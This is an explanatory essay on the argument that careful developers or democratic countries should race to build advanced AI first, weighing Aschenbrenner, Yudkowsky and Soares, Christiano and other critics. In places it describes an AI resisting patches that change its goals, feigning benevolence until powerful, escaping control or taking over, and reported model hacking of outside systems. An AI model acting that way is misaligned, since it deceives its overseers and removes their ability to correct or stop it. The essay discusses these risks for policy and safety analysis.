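# Whether to speed up AI development so that a safe AI is built before a destructive one

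## What the race argument says

The race argument is that people who fear advanced artificial intelligence should build it quickly, because otherwise someone less careful will build it first. It comes up in debates on AI safety and national AI policy, and versions of it date from at least 1999, when such AI was entirely hypothetical. Most people who reject the argument share the fear, but they reply that a developer in a hurry has less time to learn what it is building, so even the careful developer's system may cause a catastrophe.

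A careful developer that stops to study its system may lose its lead to a rival that takes fewer precautions or would put AI to worse use. But if it hurries to stay ahead, it may launch a system it does not understand.

### Terms

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything, including social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are too loosely joined to count as a single mind.

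A destructive AI is an advanced AI whose arrival causes a catastrophe, and a non-destructive AI is one whose arrival does not, whether or not it does much good. These definitions do not depend on what the builders intended. Bostrom described people who deliberately build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, and also a well-meaning team that makes a mistake in the goal system and ends up with a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

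The paperclip case is an example of loss of control, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, mentioned Google Maps directing drivers over the edge of a canyon, a fault that Google can patch. He worried about a system powerful enough to refuse the patch. An agent that judges its options by its present goal would have reason to refuse a patch that changes that goal, because the change would make it less likely to achieve it. Bostrom presented this reasoning as reassuring, since a friendly AI would want to stay friendly, but it applies equally to the paperclip maker.

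Understanding means what developers know about how a system works, what it aims at and how it will behave in new situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, explained how a team could build a powerful system without this knowledge. Natural selection produced human intelligence without insight, by keeping chance mutations that worked. Researchers could similarly keep combining working algorithms until the result was intelligent, and never learn how the whole system worked. Engineers normally avoid this by restricting themselves to designs whose behavior they can predict. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will compute, but computer chips multiply reliably because their designers chose circuits they understood.

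Training a large AI model is more like selection than like building a bridge. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and developers don't need to know why those numbers work.

Testing can only partly show whether an AI is safe. Alexander pointed out that a system about as clever as a cow has few options, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do with the options of a superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop.

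### The premises

Set out in steps, the race argument goes like this:

1. Someone will build advanced AI, whether or not any particular developer abstains.
2. Developers differ in how much care they take, or in what they would use the AI for.
3. The first such system largely shapes what follows.
4. If the careful developer goes faster, it is likelier to be first.

Therefore the careful developer should go faster.

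The case for inevitability rests mostly on incentives. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantage it brings would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. But even if a rival is inevitable in the long run, the race argument works only if that rival is close enough for delay to matter. If the rival is forty years away, a careful developer can take an extra five years without losing anything.

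The claim that developers differ can mean that they differ in care or in intentions. Alexander put the first version most plainly, as a contest between "Dr. Good", who will test and adjust an AI for as long as it takes, and "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first and does not think about the danger. Other people worry about the intentions of a "Dr. Evil", who builds a perfectly obedient AI and uses it for conquest. Alexander was almost cheerful about Dr. Evil, because if anybody could control the first superintelligence, that would already be better than he had any right to expect. Somebody who thinks control is the easy part will fear Dr. Evil more than Dr. Amoral, and may want to race against a highly competent rival.

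The race argument assumes that it matters a great deal which AI is built first. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no equal and be able to block any attempt to interfere with its top goal. He also thought AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days rather than years, which would leave nobody time to catch up. Alexander expected that if progress were gradual, there would be many AIs of about equal ability, and people could adjust them as they went along. In that case, it would matter less which AI came first.

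Going faster improves a developer's chance of being first only if rivals do not speed up by as much in response, which is the subject of the formal race models. The careful developer also starts at a disadvantage, because building an AI is quicker without spending years on its behaviour. Alexander wrote that Dr. Amoral, who skips that work, "will win any fair fight." Dr. Good therefore needs some compensating advantage, and Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the stakes and join the careful team.

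### The counterweight

One objection to the race argument is that speeding up development leaves less time to understand the system being built. Dr. Good's system is safer than Dr. Amoral's because of the years spent testing it. Without those years, the two systems become more alike, whatever their builders intended.

A developer can go faster by building its system more quickly or by spending less time studying it, and only the second reduces the time for study. Suppose a rival will launch in six years, and a careful developer needs five years to build its system and two more to study it. The careful developer will finish in seven years and lose. If extra money cuts the building time to three years, it will finish in five and still have two years to study the system. If it cannot build any faster and instead cuts the study to six months, it will finish in five and a half years and also win,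 but with a quarter of the study time it had planned.

Even a developer that speeds up by spending more money may end up understanding its system less well. Some of the knowledge it needs will come from academic work or from other people's experience with weaker systems, and that knowledge takes time to accumulate. If the system is ready for study two years sooner, AI safety research will have had two fewer years to develop.

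### Three meanings of "speeding up"

The phrase covers three different changes: one developer overtaking another, one country overtaking another, and the whole field moving faster.

The premises apply directly to one developer overtaking another. Applying them to countries requires also assuming that the project likely to win in the favoured country is more careful than its foreign competitor, or that its government would use the result better. Even if a country leads, the first of its companies to succeed might be the least careful one.

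The race argument does not directly support speeding up the whole field. If a rival is on course to finish in 2032 and the careful developer in 2034, and cheaper chips bring both dates forward by two years, the rival still wins and everyone has two fewer years to understand what is coming. There may be other reasons to speed up the whole field, such as earlier medical benefits or a separate danger that AI could avert, but those are different arguments that need their own evidence.

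Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, went further and argued that speeding up progress in general does harm. "FAI" is short for Friendly AI, his name for AI whose goals are reliably benevolent. Yudkowsky thought that building it required a long chain of insights, each depending on the one before. He thought people could assemble an unfriendly AI from many pieces developed in parallel, using computing power to make up for gaps in theory. Faster economic growth adds researchers and computers but does not shorten that chain. He therefore wished for slower growth, and for a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 instead of 2035.

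Readers objected at once, and one put the chance that every step in this reasoning held at under 1%. Others suspected that a stagnant economy would make people more reckless and less cooperative. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to the post, argued that growth should make work in a given area less parallel, which would favour projects that depend on long chains of insight. Another essay, *Differential technological development*, used survey estimates of various global risks to examine how faster AI progress would change the total risk. On a simple reading of the survey, it found that faster progress could easily reduce exposure to the most extreme risks, but other plausible values for a few hard-to-estimate quantities reversed the result.

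One action can speed up AI development in more than one of these senses. Alexander was writing about the newly founded OpenAI, whose co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, planned to make its work freely available. In his example, if Dr. Good discovers the basic principles of AI and publishes them while still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the tests. The careful group's head start then speeds up the whole field, and the most careless person in it determines how fast it moves.

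### Early versions, 1999 to 2014

In the oldest versions of the argument, the race was against another technology. Around 2000, several futurists expected molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and feared it would be used to make weapons or self-replicating devices that would consume the living world. A satirical post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reprints a 1999 message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. He thought a nanotechnology war could come as early as 2003 and that his own AI project would finish in 2006 at the earliest. He wrote that, given those dates, he was not being picky about what kind of superhuman intelligence he would accept.

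Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the calmer form of the argument. Superintelligence has its own dangers, but humanity will have to face them eventually. A superintelligence that turned out well would help with other threats, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His essay the next year turned this into advice on timing. Bostrom gave no numbers, but his reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is *a*, because a superintelligence that goes well removes the threat from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is *a* + *n* − *an*. If *a* is 20% and *n* is 10%, for example, the totals are 20% and 28%.

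The calculation assumes *a* is the same in either order. If hurrying to get superintelligence first pushed *a* above 28%, the advantage would be gone. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise overall risk seemed to be "implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible." He did not discuss what to do when care and speed conflict.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, explained why he had changed his mind about hurrying. He used to warn that anyone who delayed for safety would lose to projects that did not. In late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have been lethal. His earlier arguments had compared his project with other people's, and he now thought that this comparison could not show whether his own design would work. "I understood that I was not being graded on a curve," he wrote,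 meaning that even the best project in the world could still kill everyone. He suspected that other researchers found it much easier to picture a competitor's headline than their own mistake.

Most of the later dispute already appears in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one. Anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would therefore probably finish second and have no influence on the outcome. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, Legg preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. Vladimir Nesov answered that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome, though he allowed that a design with even a 1% chance of success would be worth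 launching if doom were otherwise 99.9% likely. Carl Shulman thought it could be legitimate in principle to cut precautions to beat someone more reckless, so long as the better odds of winning outweighed the worse expected result of winning. But he worried that people could easily apply that reasoning with a bias in their own favour.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described the race between AI builders in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a short article for a general philosophy magazine. They were answering readers who wondered why developers could not simply confine a dangerous AI and keep it off the internet. They replied that confinement might only delay the danger. If one team has built and confined such a system, other teams are probably close behind and may be less cautious, and governments that want to be first may reward speed over safety.

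The article also described a "computing overhang". If hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence takes longer to develop, there will be enough computing power to run enormous numbers of copies as soon as the software works, and the change from human to machine control could be very sudden. People who favour building AI early now make a related point about "compute overhang", the computing power that would build up during a deliberate pause. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wanted more research on how to make AI friendly, and their list of strategic questions included how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race. They did not argue for building AI early, and nowhere urged careful teams to hurry.

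## The case for getting there first

By the mid-2020s, some people who took the risk of losing control of AI seriously were urging democratic countries to speed up AI development. The fullest version of their case came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, a group formed to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well before China does.

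Aschenbrenner's case starts from military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, but no great advantage in troops or tanks. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night, who could do decades of weapons research in a few years. A lead of one to three years might then matter as much as the coalition's technological lead did in Iraq. He thought it might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

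Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, gave another reason to fear coming second. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, told a podcast that AI is different because each generation helps to build the next. The country in front would also improve faster, and the other might never catch up.

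Both arguments hold only if the first superintelligence is decisive almost at once. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives reasons to doubt this. Chinese laboratories would probably follow American ones closely, and the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb when the Soviet Union tested one four years after the first American test. If turning superintelligence into military dominance takes longer than the lead lasts, there will be two superintelligent powers, and which came first will matter less.

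### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner expected the most dangerous period to begin when AI could do AI research itself. Systems might then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months, and methods that had controlled the earlier systems might fail on the later ones. A developer at that point might want to stop for six months to check its system, or might want to move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A developer with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month stop, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken four months before it finished the work.

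The argument therefore supports building a wide lead, and speed is only one way to do that. A developer that finishes a year sooner gains no time for safety if a rival then copies the result. Aschenbrenner's most urgent request was for better security at AI companies. He thought China could easily steal their main research ideas or trained models, and that the companies had 12 to 24 months to prevent it.

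He also wanted the United States to use its lead in negotiation. He considered an early AI treaty fanciful. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months of AI progress were decisive, a country that cheated could win outright. He therefore proposed offering China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith makes the milder claim that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead.

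Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation system, in which countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. But that bargain mostly restrained countries that had no bomb. It did not stop the Soviet Union, the rival in the race, which already had thousands of warheads.

### Defence against later AIs

A careful developer achieves little by finishing first if a careless one launches a destructive AI a year later. Bostrom's calculation about nanotechnology applies here, with the careless developer's AI as the later threat. If the careful AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one has a 30% chance, the total risk is 37% when both launch. The total risk falls to 10% if the careful AI launches first and, as long as it doesn't cause a catastrophe itself, prevents the other launch.

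Hostile states and terrorists are also part of the threat. Aschenbrenner cited North Korea, which the US government believes has a biological weapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. Millions of automated biologists could remove that limit. As AI spreads, there might be a period when many people can build weapons of mass destruction and nobody can stop them. A careful developer that had a much more powerful AI by then could use it to design defences and detect dangerous projects, and its government could enforce rules against those projects.

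An AI strong enough to defend against a destructive AI could also do enormous damage if its developer had made a mistake in its goals. Using AI for defence therefore requires the careful developer to understand its system better, at the moment when it has the least time to study it.

Other countries might also attack before the defences were ready. Aschenbrenner himself expected countries to be strongly tempted to disable a rival's computing centres before that rival pulled irreversibly ahead. A government that feared permanent defeat would have little reason to believe that the leading country's AI was purely defensive, particularly if that AI could also disable the government's nuclear weapons.

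### A controlled AI in the wrong hands

The third argument for racing is that a dictatorship that built advanced AI first might last indefinitely, even if nobody ever lost control of an AI. Dictators have always depended on other people, and soldiers can refuse to fire, police can change sides and officers can plan a coup. Aschenbrenner described a state in which robots did the work of the army and the police and obeyed one leader perfectly, while AI systems watched every citizen for dissent and detected lies with near-perfect accuracy. Nobody inside the country could then overthrow the government, and if it also had military dominance, nobody outside could either.

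The danger here is Alexander's "Dr. Evil" in charge of a country. Better control of AI makes it worse, because a ruler can do more with a machine that does exactly what he says. Aschenbrenner said he wanted the United States to win because he feared a system that could no longer find and correct its own errors. His reason was not simply that American values are better, and he did not claim to know which values are right.

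The strength of this argument depends on what the Chinese government would do with such power, and Aschenbrenner admitted that he did not know its intentions. He relied on its record, including mass surveillance, the detention of about a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks its aims are narrower. In a podcast interview, *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he said that China wants Taiwan, deference from most of Asia and the United States out of the region, but does not realistically expect to dominate the Americas or win over Western Europe. That outcome would be bad for many people, but it would not be the permanent world dictatorship that Aschenbrenner's essay describes. However, a government may have modest aims now because its power is limited.

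The same argument also applies to the winner. Cowen (2026) favours fast development, but said in the blog post *The AI arms race* that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself." He mentioned the Vietnam War and thought the United States might behave worse if nothing constrained it. He proposed combining technological acceleration with some of the anti-war movement's suspicion of the American state. The technology would not stop an American president from using obedient robot police, so the case for an American victory depends on courts, elections and other institutions that the same technology could weaken.

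### What became of Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Aschenbrenner made his argument urgent by predicting when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, would arrive. His essay forecast that this would happen as soon as 2027, as Kannegieter (2024) noted in a critical review for Lawfare. As of December 2026, the forecast could still prove right, and some signs support it. In September, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was launching products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and that its models had hacked outside systems.

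The forecast about government control looks weaker. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, an essay that favours rapid development, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028 in something like the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme in 2024. But on September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Basu described it, the companies will keep developing AI and police themselves through "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding." For now the government has left development to private companies, though the accord mentions possible future laws and the period in Aschenbrenner's forecast has not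 ended.

Aschenbrenner also told his readers to assume that China would make an all-out effort to reach AGI. Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, describes a more patient strategy that observers call "fast follow." China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept being a year or two behind in the meantime, and try to get ahead in applying AI. In his February 2026 interview, Cowen thought China would usually be about a year behind. He expected the gap to stay small because knowledge spreads quickly and Chinese companies "distill" American models, training their own models on the American models' output. Aschenbrenner was right that the American lead would be hard to keep, but theft is only one reason.

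### Winning the race as American policy

The race became official policy in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race." The plan's official introduction describes a race for "global dominance" and calls for faster innovation, more AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. It promises prosperity, competitiveness and national security. A person could support the plan for these reasons without believing that AI is unusually dangerous.

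Trump connected winning to safety more directly in September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help to address the risks. He allowed for some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who, he said, talked about things that would not happen.

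Members of both parties have used similar language. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters." Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, warned that China would use a lead to improve its weapons and attack American industry online. Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quoted both and disagreed, arguing that China quickly acquires whatever American companies discover. Two critics of the race idea collected earlier examples in Lawfare. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by innovating faster and sparing developers European-style regulation, and industry lobbyists used the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

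Cowen's position on speed is close to the government's. His column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* appeared in The Free Press in March 2026, with a subtitle saying that governments are tempted to slow AI down but America's enemies will not. In a later column there, he wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI, in answer to a friend's question.

A strategy from the research organisation RAND tries to account for both the American advantage in AI and the fear of catastrophe. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*. RAND thinks too little is known about the path to superintelligence to choose one best policy, so the United States should pay now to keep its options open. That includes funding safety research, monitoring who has large amounts of computing power, developing ways to verify international agreements and planning for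 emergencies.

Most of the political statements contain only half of Aschenbrenner's argument. They explain why China must not win, but do not mention that an American AI might escape control. A leader who believes only that half has no reason to use a lead to work on safety, and would probably use it to get further ahead.

### What winning is worth

Some opponents of racing call it a suicide race, in which everybody dies no matter who wins. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, rejected that description in an online discussion in 2023, although he also wanted developers to stop racing. He said that if the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, winning has a real and potentially huge benefit.

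In his example, a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at about 10% and thinks somebody else would probably cause it even if the developer held back. The developer could then conclude that going faster adds 0.03 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe for every point it adds to its own share of the future, whether that means profit or influence over how people use AI. Telling a developer with those beliefs that racing is against its interests will not make it stop.

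But every developer can make the same calculation. Suppose ten developers each speed up by enough to gain ten points of share if the others did not speed up, and each adds 0.3 points of risk. Their gains cancel out because the shares cannot add up to more than 100%, but the total risk rises by three points.

Christiano concluded that nobody should take a 10% risk on everyone's behalf, even though winning would be valuable. He usually recommended keeping the risk of takeover below 1%. He thought that even at that level, a government should not let developers go ahead without wider public input.

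In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put two countries' incentives into a table, then argue against the view behind it. The first number in each pair is what country A gets, and the second is what country B gets.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, and it depends only on the order of the numbers.

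Racing is the best choice in the table only if a race between two countries is better for each than losing to a rival that races alone. Aschenbrenner thought it was better, because he feared a permanent dictatorship. Someone who expects a close race to end in loss of control of AI would rank that race (2 in the table) below losing to the rival (0), and so would hold back even if the rival raced.

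### Whether the leader would spend its lead

A lead makes the first AI safer only if the leader is willing to use it up on safety work, and the leader will rarely know how long it is. Suppose a developer could launch today with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and each month of further safety work would lower that by one percentage point. Its rival is equally likely to be ready in any month from the seventh to the eighteenth, so the lead averages about a year. The developer can work for six months with no chance of being overtaken, which lowers the risk of catastrophe to 14%. A seventh month would lower it to 13% but give the rival a one in twelve chance of launching first. The extra month is worth taking only if a win for the rival would be at most a quarter as bad as a certain catastrophe. A leader who thinks it would be worse than that will launch after six months, with about half of the average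 lead unused.

The more the leader in the AI race fears an authoritarian victory, the less of its lead it will give up for safety. That fear is the main reason Aschenbrenner gave for wanting the lead.

Several companies also share a national lead. Cowen observed that the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are about equally good. Even if all three companies are a year ahead of China, none can stop for a year without falling behind the other two. The country's first launch would then come when its fastest company was ready.

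One reply is that developers can commit themselves before the pressure is at its worst. They could promise to pause at a certain level of capability, or to give safety work a fixed share of their computing power. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to reporting that the company broke this promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Basu also mentioned a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Neither case shows that fear of China was the reason, but both weaken the idea that a leading company will use its lead for safety because it once said it would. At a minimum, outsiders would need to be able to check whether a company was keeping its promise, and the company would need to lose something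 by breaking it.

Government backing could ease the competition between companies. A government can order all of them to stop together, and its intelligence services may know better than the companies how close the foreign rival is. It can also pay for safety work that no company would fund alone. In an earlier essay, *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner proposed an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, after the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. He agreed with Cowen that America must beat China, but objected that it was not on track to control the AI it was building. Government can only play this role if it believes in the danger. The present government prefers to let companies police themselves, and a state that took direct control of the most powerful AI would also be closer to what Cowen fears.

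Export controls on advanced chips avoid part of the problem, because they widen the lead by slowing the rival down. In the earlier example, a rival was due to launch in six years, and the careful developer needed five years to build its system and two to study it. If a shortage of chips delays the rival until the eighth year, the careful developer can finish building and studying its system without hurrying.

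Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one and estimated that the safety rules people have proposed would reduce it by perhaps 1% or 2%. A 2% reduction would leave the ratio at 9.8 to one. In his account, chip smuggling and the theft of American technology matter far more, since they could determine whether China is one to two years behind or four to five.

Controls have limits too. Aschenbrenner called them a "huge deal", but he argued that China could make good enough AI chips with older manufacturing methods and build power stations faster than the United States. A chip ban also does not stop a Chinese company from training its models on the output of American ones.

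## The case that haste makes the winner dangerous too

The arguments for building superintelligence first assume that the winner will control it. A government cannot use a superintelligence to defend itself or to bargain with China if the superintelligence pursues its own goals. Critics of racing say that haste makes this more likely, so a country could finish first and still lose everything it wanted to protect. The most pessimistic critics think a catastrophe is almost certain whoever wins, while others think only that the danger is serious and that a race adds to it.

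### Why good intentions might not matter

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the bold version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, they answer the race argument under the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They argue that current methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. People usually solve such problems by trial and error, but with a superintelligence the first bad error could kill everyone. Developers would therefore have to succeed on the first attempt, which would require understanding the system very well.

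Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. Physicists understood how the reactor worked, and the operators had careful safety manuals, which they neglected. Nobody understands the internal workings of a modern AI well enough to write such a manual. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers have "almost no chance of success", and that it therefore makes no difference whether good or bad people build the first superintelligence, since it would not simply take on its builders' preferences.

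Their conclusion depends on that "almost no chance". Suppose a careless developer's AI has a 99.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's has a 99% chance. Getting the careful developer there first then lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If the chances are 30% and 10%, it lowers it by 20 points. In both cases, developers may lack a manual and good intentions alone may achieve nothing. But in the second case, the careful developer's testing and willingness to stop make a catastrophe much less likely.

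Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim is that any superintelligence would be fatal if built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a University of Texas review of their book. In another answer on the website, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that humanity should build one someday, after taking the time to "massively improve our understanding". So a developer with a lead could, in principle, avoid the danger they describe by using the lead to gain that understanding. But if the field is as far behind as they think, the one to three years that Aschenbrenner hoped for would not be nearly enough.

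Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is hard to establish, because several things have to go wrong. A Lawfare review of their book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. If they have an 80% chance of being right on each question, and the three are independent, they have about a 51% chance of being right on all three. That would be a terrible risk, but it would leave plenty of room for one developer to do better than another.

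In the blog post *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligence would bring a significant chance of extinction, but he does not think extinction is almost certain. One of his reasons is that people might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and "multilateral". If such a design can work, it matters whether the first developer tries it.

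### The Manhattan Trap

A more moderate objection to racing does not require estimating how likely people are to lose control of AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that people like Aschenbrenner make, and argue that these assumptions also make a race so dangerous. One is that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over every other. The other is that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

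The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly. If it improved gradually, other countries would see the leader getting ahead and could catch up or interfere. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that no rival could credibly threaten to strike back.

An AI that could do all this would also be the worst one to lose control of, because if it can overpower every foreign military, it can overpower the military of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman think the assumption makes loss of control more likely as well as more harmful. They share Aschenbrenner's worry that control methods would fail after a sudden jump in ability, and they add that competition tempts each country to move researchers from control to capabilities.

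The point about harm is hard to dispute because it follows from what "decisive" means, but the point about likelihood is less secure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge that advanced AI could itself do alignment research. If it can, a sudden jump in AI's abilities might also speed up work on control. Aschenbrenner disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about whether a country could race, win by a wide margin and stay at peace throughout.

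### Whether a race would lead to war

Katzke and Futerman, like Aschenbrenner, think that a rival such as China or Russia might attack an American project before it was finished. The rival might see a limited strike on data centres, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, as less dangerous than permanent defeat. They mention a war game that simulated such a race, and in it the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

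They consider three ways the United States might race without running a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to beat them. The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult because other countries can observe large data centres, energy use and supply chains. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

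Better security, which Aschenbrenner wanted most urgently, does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal American models, China keeps up and the United States never gets its long lead, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone would attack. Their October paper describes three risks of racing: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. On war, they point out that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. They think leaders would be more likely to risk an attack if they could see a rival's AI rapidly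 improving itself.

A war could also start without either side planning to stop the other's project. Rendall and colleagues note that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Faster weapons leave less time to decide, which might tempt a weaker country to let a machine launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States might fight even without an AI race.

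These doubts weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument about war, which requires governments to understand superintelligence well and act on that understanding. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are less likely to start a war over it. But they are also less likely to worry about losing control of their own AI, which increases the risk that they will.

The argument in The Manhattan Trap applies only to those who expect superintelligence to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common aim of keeping a general technological advantage over China. A government can want better drones, stronger cyberdefences and faster economic growth without expecting to disarm its rivals. It can still build something dangerous while pursuing these aims, but its rivals have less reason to attack it.

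### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar case by revising the payoffs three times in the prisoner's dilemma they use to describe the racing view. The table shows country A's payoffs at each stage, with the changes in bold. Country B's payoffs are the mirror image.

| What happens | Racing view | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is less decisive | Cooperation is possible |
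|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | **5** |
| A races alone | 4 | 4 | **3** | 3 |
| B races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | **1** | 1 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 for the case where both sides race, because they think AI could cause a catastrophe in at least five ways. An AI might seize power, or its owners might use it for conquest. A rival might start a war to stop a project. A series of smaller disruptions might add up to a collapse, or people might hand over more and more decisions to obedient AIs until they could no longer take them back. Better control of AI would directly prevent only the first of these. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. They are probably not fully independent, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit. For example, if AIs turn out to be easy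 to control, an AI takeover becomes less likely, but misuse by the AIs' owners may become more likely.

A race also weakens the precautions that might prevent these catastrophes. Countries need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and better AI models do not make legislators or rival governments agree sooner. Much of AI safety research tests whether systems are dangerous, but this testing does little good if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails.

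Even with this first change, racing is still the better choice for each country whatever its rival does, because a country gets 1 instead of 0 by joining a race that its rival has started.

Next, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first might not give a country control over the others. If capabilities come in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing models or training on their output, and they can sabotage the leader. An AI that rapidly improved itself might open a much wider gap, but it would also be more likely to escape its country's control, and the country could not then use it to dominate anyone.

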